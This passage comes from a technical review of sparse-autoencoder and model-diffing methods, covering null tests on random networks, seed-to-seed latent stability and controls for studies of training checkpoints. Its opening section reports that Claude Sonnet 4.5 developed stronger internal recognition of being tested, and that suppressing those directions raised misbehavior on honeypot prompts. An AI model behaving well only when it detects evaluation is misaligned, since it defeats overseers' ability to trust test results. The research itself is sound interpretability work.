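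Anthropic applied model diffing to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and reported the results in the model's system card (2025). It looked for features whose activity on "honeypot" prompts, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave, had increased during training. A feature for fake or suspicious content was among those that grew substantially. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests had become more prominent during training.

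The feature's label is broader than recognizing a test, so its growth alone doesn't establish that the model was recognizing tests. Anthropic also suppressed this feature and other directions linked to tests, and the model then mentioned less often that it was being tested. On 100 honeypot prompts, suppressing some of the directions also raised the rate of misbehavior from zero to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features caused none. These results support the interpretation that the directions, as a group, are involved in recognizing tests. But in an earlier version of the model, the activity of four such features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned, so their growth probably explains only a small part of the improvement in behavior.

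The growth was also measured in only one training run. Repeating the whole process 19 times to estimate how much the growth varies between runs would be impractical for a model of this size, but repeating one short stage might be practical. Suppressing a feature can show whether it matters in the finished model, but not whether another run would also have strengthened it.

### Comparing outputs instead

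A simpler way to find out what training changed is to compare what the models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected responses from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described the differences between responses and grouped them into general patterns. In the other, the researchers ran the responses through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents that fired more often on one model's text.

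The differences proposed by the SAE and by the language model were evaluated on 500 new prompts. Across three pairs of models, both methods predicted about equally well which model would show a behavior. The language model gave broader descriptions, such as "uses tables", while the SAE detected the characters that tables contain. Only the language model detected that one fine-tuned model's average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

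This doesn't test the methods in the rest of this section, because the SAE analyzed only the finished text, not the activations of the models being compared. But it does set a standard for those methods, which should reveal something that the outputs alone don't. The formatting change that Du and colleagues found could have been discovered without an SAE, because the share of correctly formatted answers in the outputs rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Their dictionary added the directions behind the change and a way to reproduce it.

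Comparing models' internals can be more useful when a change rarely shows in their responses. In one of the three pairs, developers had trained a model to assume that its user was female. Neither method found this, because the model almost never revealed the assumption in its responses. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it, but they didn't test this.

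## Null tests and repeated runs

An SAE can reconstruct activations well, and a language model can describe its latents convincingly, even if the network has learned nothing. To check for this, researchers have removed the learning and kept everything else the same, either by training SAEs on networks with random weights or by fixing parts of an SAE at random values. They have also trained the same SAE repeatedly on the same activations to see which latents recur.

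### Untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One random version was the checkpoint from step 0. For two others, they replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One of these two kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector.

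A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged which marked tokens in a set of texts fitted each description. The score is the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores for the trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped. Explained variance was also similar in many settings.

In a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. The random vectors remove nearly all information about the text from the activations, so the control shows that the score can be low, but not which kind of structure makes it high.

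Random versions of Pythia-70M scored lower than the trained model, and this gap narrowed as model size increased. That is mildly reassuring for studies of training, which often use small Pythia models, but each study would need to check the gap for its own model.

Text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, which probably explains much of the result. Any one word is rare, and its starting vector can remain distinct enough after random layers for a latent to detect it. A description such as "the word century" is then easy to get right. Heap and colleagues also consider that random layers may make activations sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which explanation matters more.

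One clear difference between the trained and random models was how specific their latents were to single tokens. The researchers measured this using the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

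Tests with labels may also distinguish trained networks from random ones better than descriptions do. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks. They caution that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare.

Some measures in the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues would work for the same test on language models. One is sparse probing, which finds the latent whose average activity differs most between examples with and without a property, then tests how well that latent predicts the property. It requires only labels and activations, so it works on an untrained network. Loss recovered is unsuitable because an untrained network predicts badly with or without the SAE.

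### What an early latent can show

These results suggest that the single-token latents and initialization features at Pythia's step 0 aren't evidence of learning. An increase in latents that fire on many related tokens, especially in later layers, is better evidence because it doesn't appear in random networks.

The step-0 checkpoint and a trained model with randomized weights are different baselines. Heap and colleagues found that the randomized models resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 model did, and they suspect this is because their method preserves the size of the trained weights. Step 0 shows what existed before training, while randomizing a later checkpoint shows what weights of that size can produce without learned structure, so it may be the fairer comparison for that checkpoint.

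### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained networks but made part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they fixed the encoder weights at random values and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds.

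The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at once.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

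The fourth measure was an automated interpretability score, on which guessing scores 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one with its decoder kept near random scored 0.88. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on the standard measures, but no single baseline does well on all of them. The probing score they highlight comes from the random decoder, and the editing score from the decoder kept near random. In 30 comparisons across three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAE scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

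Trained dictionaries also gave better reconstructions in the image model DINOv2. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that SAEs with random decoders left more variance unexplained in every setting, even though they used more active latents.

The baselines are most useful for showing what doesn't affect each measure. Interpretability scores and sparse probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) leaves SAEs with scrambled decoders out of its probing test because they would score exactly the same as the originals. A high score with a random decoder therefore doesn't mean the firing patterns are random too.

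The random encoder is a better test of firing patterns, and it made most latents much harder to interpret. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With tens of thousands of random latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property.

Causal editing tests whether changing the latents can alter one fact and leave others alone. The test involves learning which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the one fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, and the random decoder's 0.55 is poor. In the other two layers, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines' similar scores there are weak evidence about SAEs, because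 the edits barely worked with any of them.

### How random a nearly random decoder is

An SAE whose decoder directions are kept close to their random starting values edits facts as well as a fully trained one, and this result is the hardest to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying close enough to any starting direction for the constrained decoder to reach it. They infer that the SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions.

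However, the limit leaves more room for learning than that calculation suggests. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature's direction, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The latent can then learn the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, as the limit requires. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6, nearly 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A latent pointing in this direction would fail the usual matching cutoff of 0.7, even though it has learned something about the feature.

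A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the largest possible cosine with the feature to 0.31. Under that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the probing score to 0.64, but the editing score was still 0.68. Learned directions therefore probably explain only part of the result. The editing test also involves learning which latents to edit, and it can use many at once, so no single latent has to match a feature.

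Korznikov and colleagues also tracked a normal SAE during its training. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had moved little from their random starting points. SAEs trained briefly to save compute could therefore show good reconstruction while their dictionaries are still largely random.

### Rare features in synthetic data

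Korznikov and colleagues also ran the synthetic test with 3,200 known directions, in which most SAEs recovered almost none of them. All features were equally common in that test. In a second version, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, which is closer to language.

All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If SAEs trained on real activations behave similarly, a missing latent at any checkpoint is weak evidence that the network lacks a rare feature.

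TopK also did best on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. This doesn't establish that it recovers more of the true features in real networks, where the true features are unknown. The researchers didn't test crosscoders with random parts, so it's unclear how far their results apply to studies that use one shared dictionary for many checkpoints.

### A defense based on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend SAEs against a different criticism. On an earlier benchmark, AxBench, simple methods had beaten SAEs at steering a model toward a topic. They suspected that the latents had poor labels, so they matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

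On several of the Stack Exchange forums, steering the model with SAEs then worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. One selection step favored latents with a strong effect on the output, but omitting it made only a modest difference. Latents chosen by the inputs that activate them therefore often had the expected effect on the model's writing.

This is good evidence that some latents have accurate labels and real effects. The method keeps only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so it doesn't show how common such latents are. Jørgensen and Hansen also didn't steer with partly random SAEs, so their results don't rebut Korznikov and colleagues. Steering with those SAEs would be a demanding test, because steering uses one decoder direction at a time.

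### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs recovered a fixed list of features, retraining one from new random weights would produce the same list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on one component of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights.

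Latents were matched one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

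Some of the latents without a counterpart have clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who found this latent at one checkpoint but not at the next could easily conclude that the network had lost the feature.

The share of latents that recurred fell with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. The warm-started ReLU series of Xu and colleagues may therefore have less run-to-run noise than the separate TopK dictionaries of Stecher and colleagues.

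### Unstable latents and what they contribute

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's direction. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

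Removing the stable latents did far more damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. They did this to make the comparison fairer, because unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Seed noise therefore affects results about a model's most influential latents less than it affects counts of births and deaths, which weight every latent equally.

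The table shows results for Pythia-160M, one of the most common models in studies of training. Each cell gives the percentage of unstable latents, then stable ones.

| Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 / 42 | 11 / 56 | 5 / 63 |
| 7 | 6 / 51 | 10 / 57 | 47 / 32 |
| 10 | 6 / 46 | 8 / 53 | 11 / 46 |

A larger dictionary made layer 4 more stable but layer 7 far less stable. A noise estimate from one layer or dictionary size therefore can't be used for another.

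### Different latents in the same space

Two SAEs can capture the same part of activation space with different latents. Suppose one has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and the other has latents along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$$

These directions are also perpendicular and of length 1, and they span the same space. But the largest cosine between a latent from one set and a latent from the other is 0.67, so none match at a cutoff of 0.7.

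Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect in synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, while those for the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still found roughly the same plane.

In GPT-2, the evidence is less direct. The unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 65% of the available dimensions, compared with 81% for stable ones. Two spaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. The stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE, which worked about as well on another. Some of the instability therefore seems to come from SAEs dividing up the same region in different ways, though the researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

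Studies of checkpoints could compare groups of latents. If the individual latents change between two checkpoints but the space they span doesn't, the network may not have changed either.

### Whether more data helps

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million-token version's early on, but individual latents took much longer to converge. For Gemma 2 2B, the table shows the percentage of latents that had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE, under the same rule Paulo and Belrose used.

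| SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28 | 41 | 47 |
| BatchTopK | 2 | 17 | 29 |

More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell, then levelled off near 8%.

The smallest training budget in the table is about 20 times what Stecher and colleagues used for each SAE. Their matches depend on when latents fire and include only common latents, so the 2% figure doesn't apply directly. But it makes repeated SAE runs more important in studies with so little SAE training.

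### Matches that come from the starting weights

A shared seed can create the opposite error, in which latents match because they started out identical. Suppose two SAEs start with the same random directions, and a latent in each ends up with a cosine of 0.9 to their shared starting direction. Even if the two latents moved in unrelated directions, the cosine between them is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, high enough to count as a match.

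Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about Gemma Scope, a widely used collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably helped another research group match Gemma Scope latents between neighboring layers.

Shared starting weights may also have affected Ghosh and colleagues' study of training data. They report that even at 5 million tokens, encoder and decoder matching chose the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents. In two of their three example pairs from ReLU SAEs, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries. With independent starting weights, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10,000 for each pair. The SAEs therefore probably shared their starting weights, which may explain some of the agreement.

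For checkpoints, reusing a seed could therefore make features look too persistent, particularly if SAE training is short. Using different seeds makes them look too short-lived, but the size of that error is easy to measure.

### Controls for a study of checkpoints

Matching SAEs with different seeds on the same checkpoint sets the noise level, which researchers can then use to correct the match rate between checkpoints. Suppose 60% of latents match between two such SAEs, and 45% match between SAEs from neighboring checkpoints. If the chance of missing a match is the same in both cases, the share of features that persisted is

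$$\frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

So about 25% of the features changed, even though 55% failed to match. Common latents recur more reliably than rare ones, so this calculation is safer if researchers do it separately for each range of firing rates.

One checkpoint isn't enough to establish the noise level for a whole training run. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, though the latents could still get high interpretability scores. The share possibly fell because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the SAE had only 16,384 latents, so SAEs trained from different seeds may have represented different tokens.

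If Pythia behaves the same way, two SAEs trained on its step-0 checkpoint would agree on very little. Many latents would then seem to appear and vanish in the first interval even without any learning. Agreement would improve as the network trained, and turnover would seem to slow. This could exaggerate the early burst of births and deaths that Stecher and colleagues found, although they match latents by activations, which may be more reliable. Training five SAEs at each of an early, a middle and a late checkpoint would test this and would require 12 extra SAEs per layer.

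The table lists this control with two others and the pretraining studies that came closest to running them.

| Control | Error it can reveal | Closest published versions |
|---|---|---|
| The full analysis at step 0 | Structure from the text or architecture that looks learned | Xu, Stecher and Ge and their colleagues include step 0; *Learning to Read Out* also trains a dictionary without the earliest checkpoints |
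| Several SAE seeds at the same checkpoint | Differences between dictionaries that look like changes in the network | Stecher and colleagues repeat their analysis with new starting weights; *Learning to Read Out* trains three dictionaries for each of its small models |
| Ablation or steering, compared with similar latents | Latents that describe activations but barely affect the output | Stecher and colleagues remove long-lived latents and a comparison group; Ge and colleagues compare top latents with random sets; Bayazit and colleagues ablate their top ten |

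Researchers who include step 0 should score its latents in the same way as later ones and report only the difference as learned, rather than treat the step 0 latents as the first stage of learning. Stecher and colleagues found similar numbers of long-lived latents in repeated SAEs. This is useful, but a stable total doesn't show that the same latents recur, and none of these studies seems to have reported a seed-to-seed match rate for each checkpoint.

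Causal tests need comparison latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the ones under study. Neither random sets nor the comparison group Stecher and colleagues used ensures this. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents, which is a rough way to correct for different firing rates.

Retraining the SAE also doesn't show whether the network would develop the same way again. Researchers have to repeat the network's own training to test that, as Chen and colleagues did for fine-tuning. The overall pattern that Ge and colleagues found recurred in repeated Pythia-160M runs, which makes it more credible than the history of any single latent.
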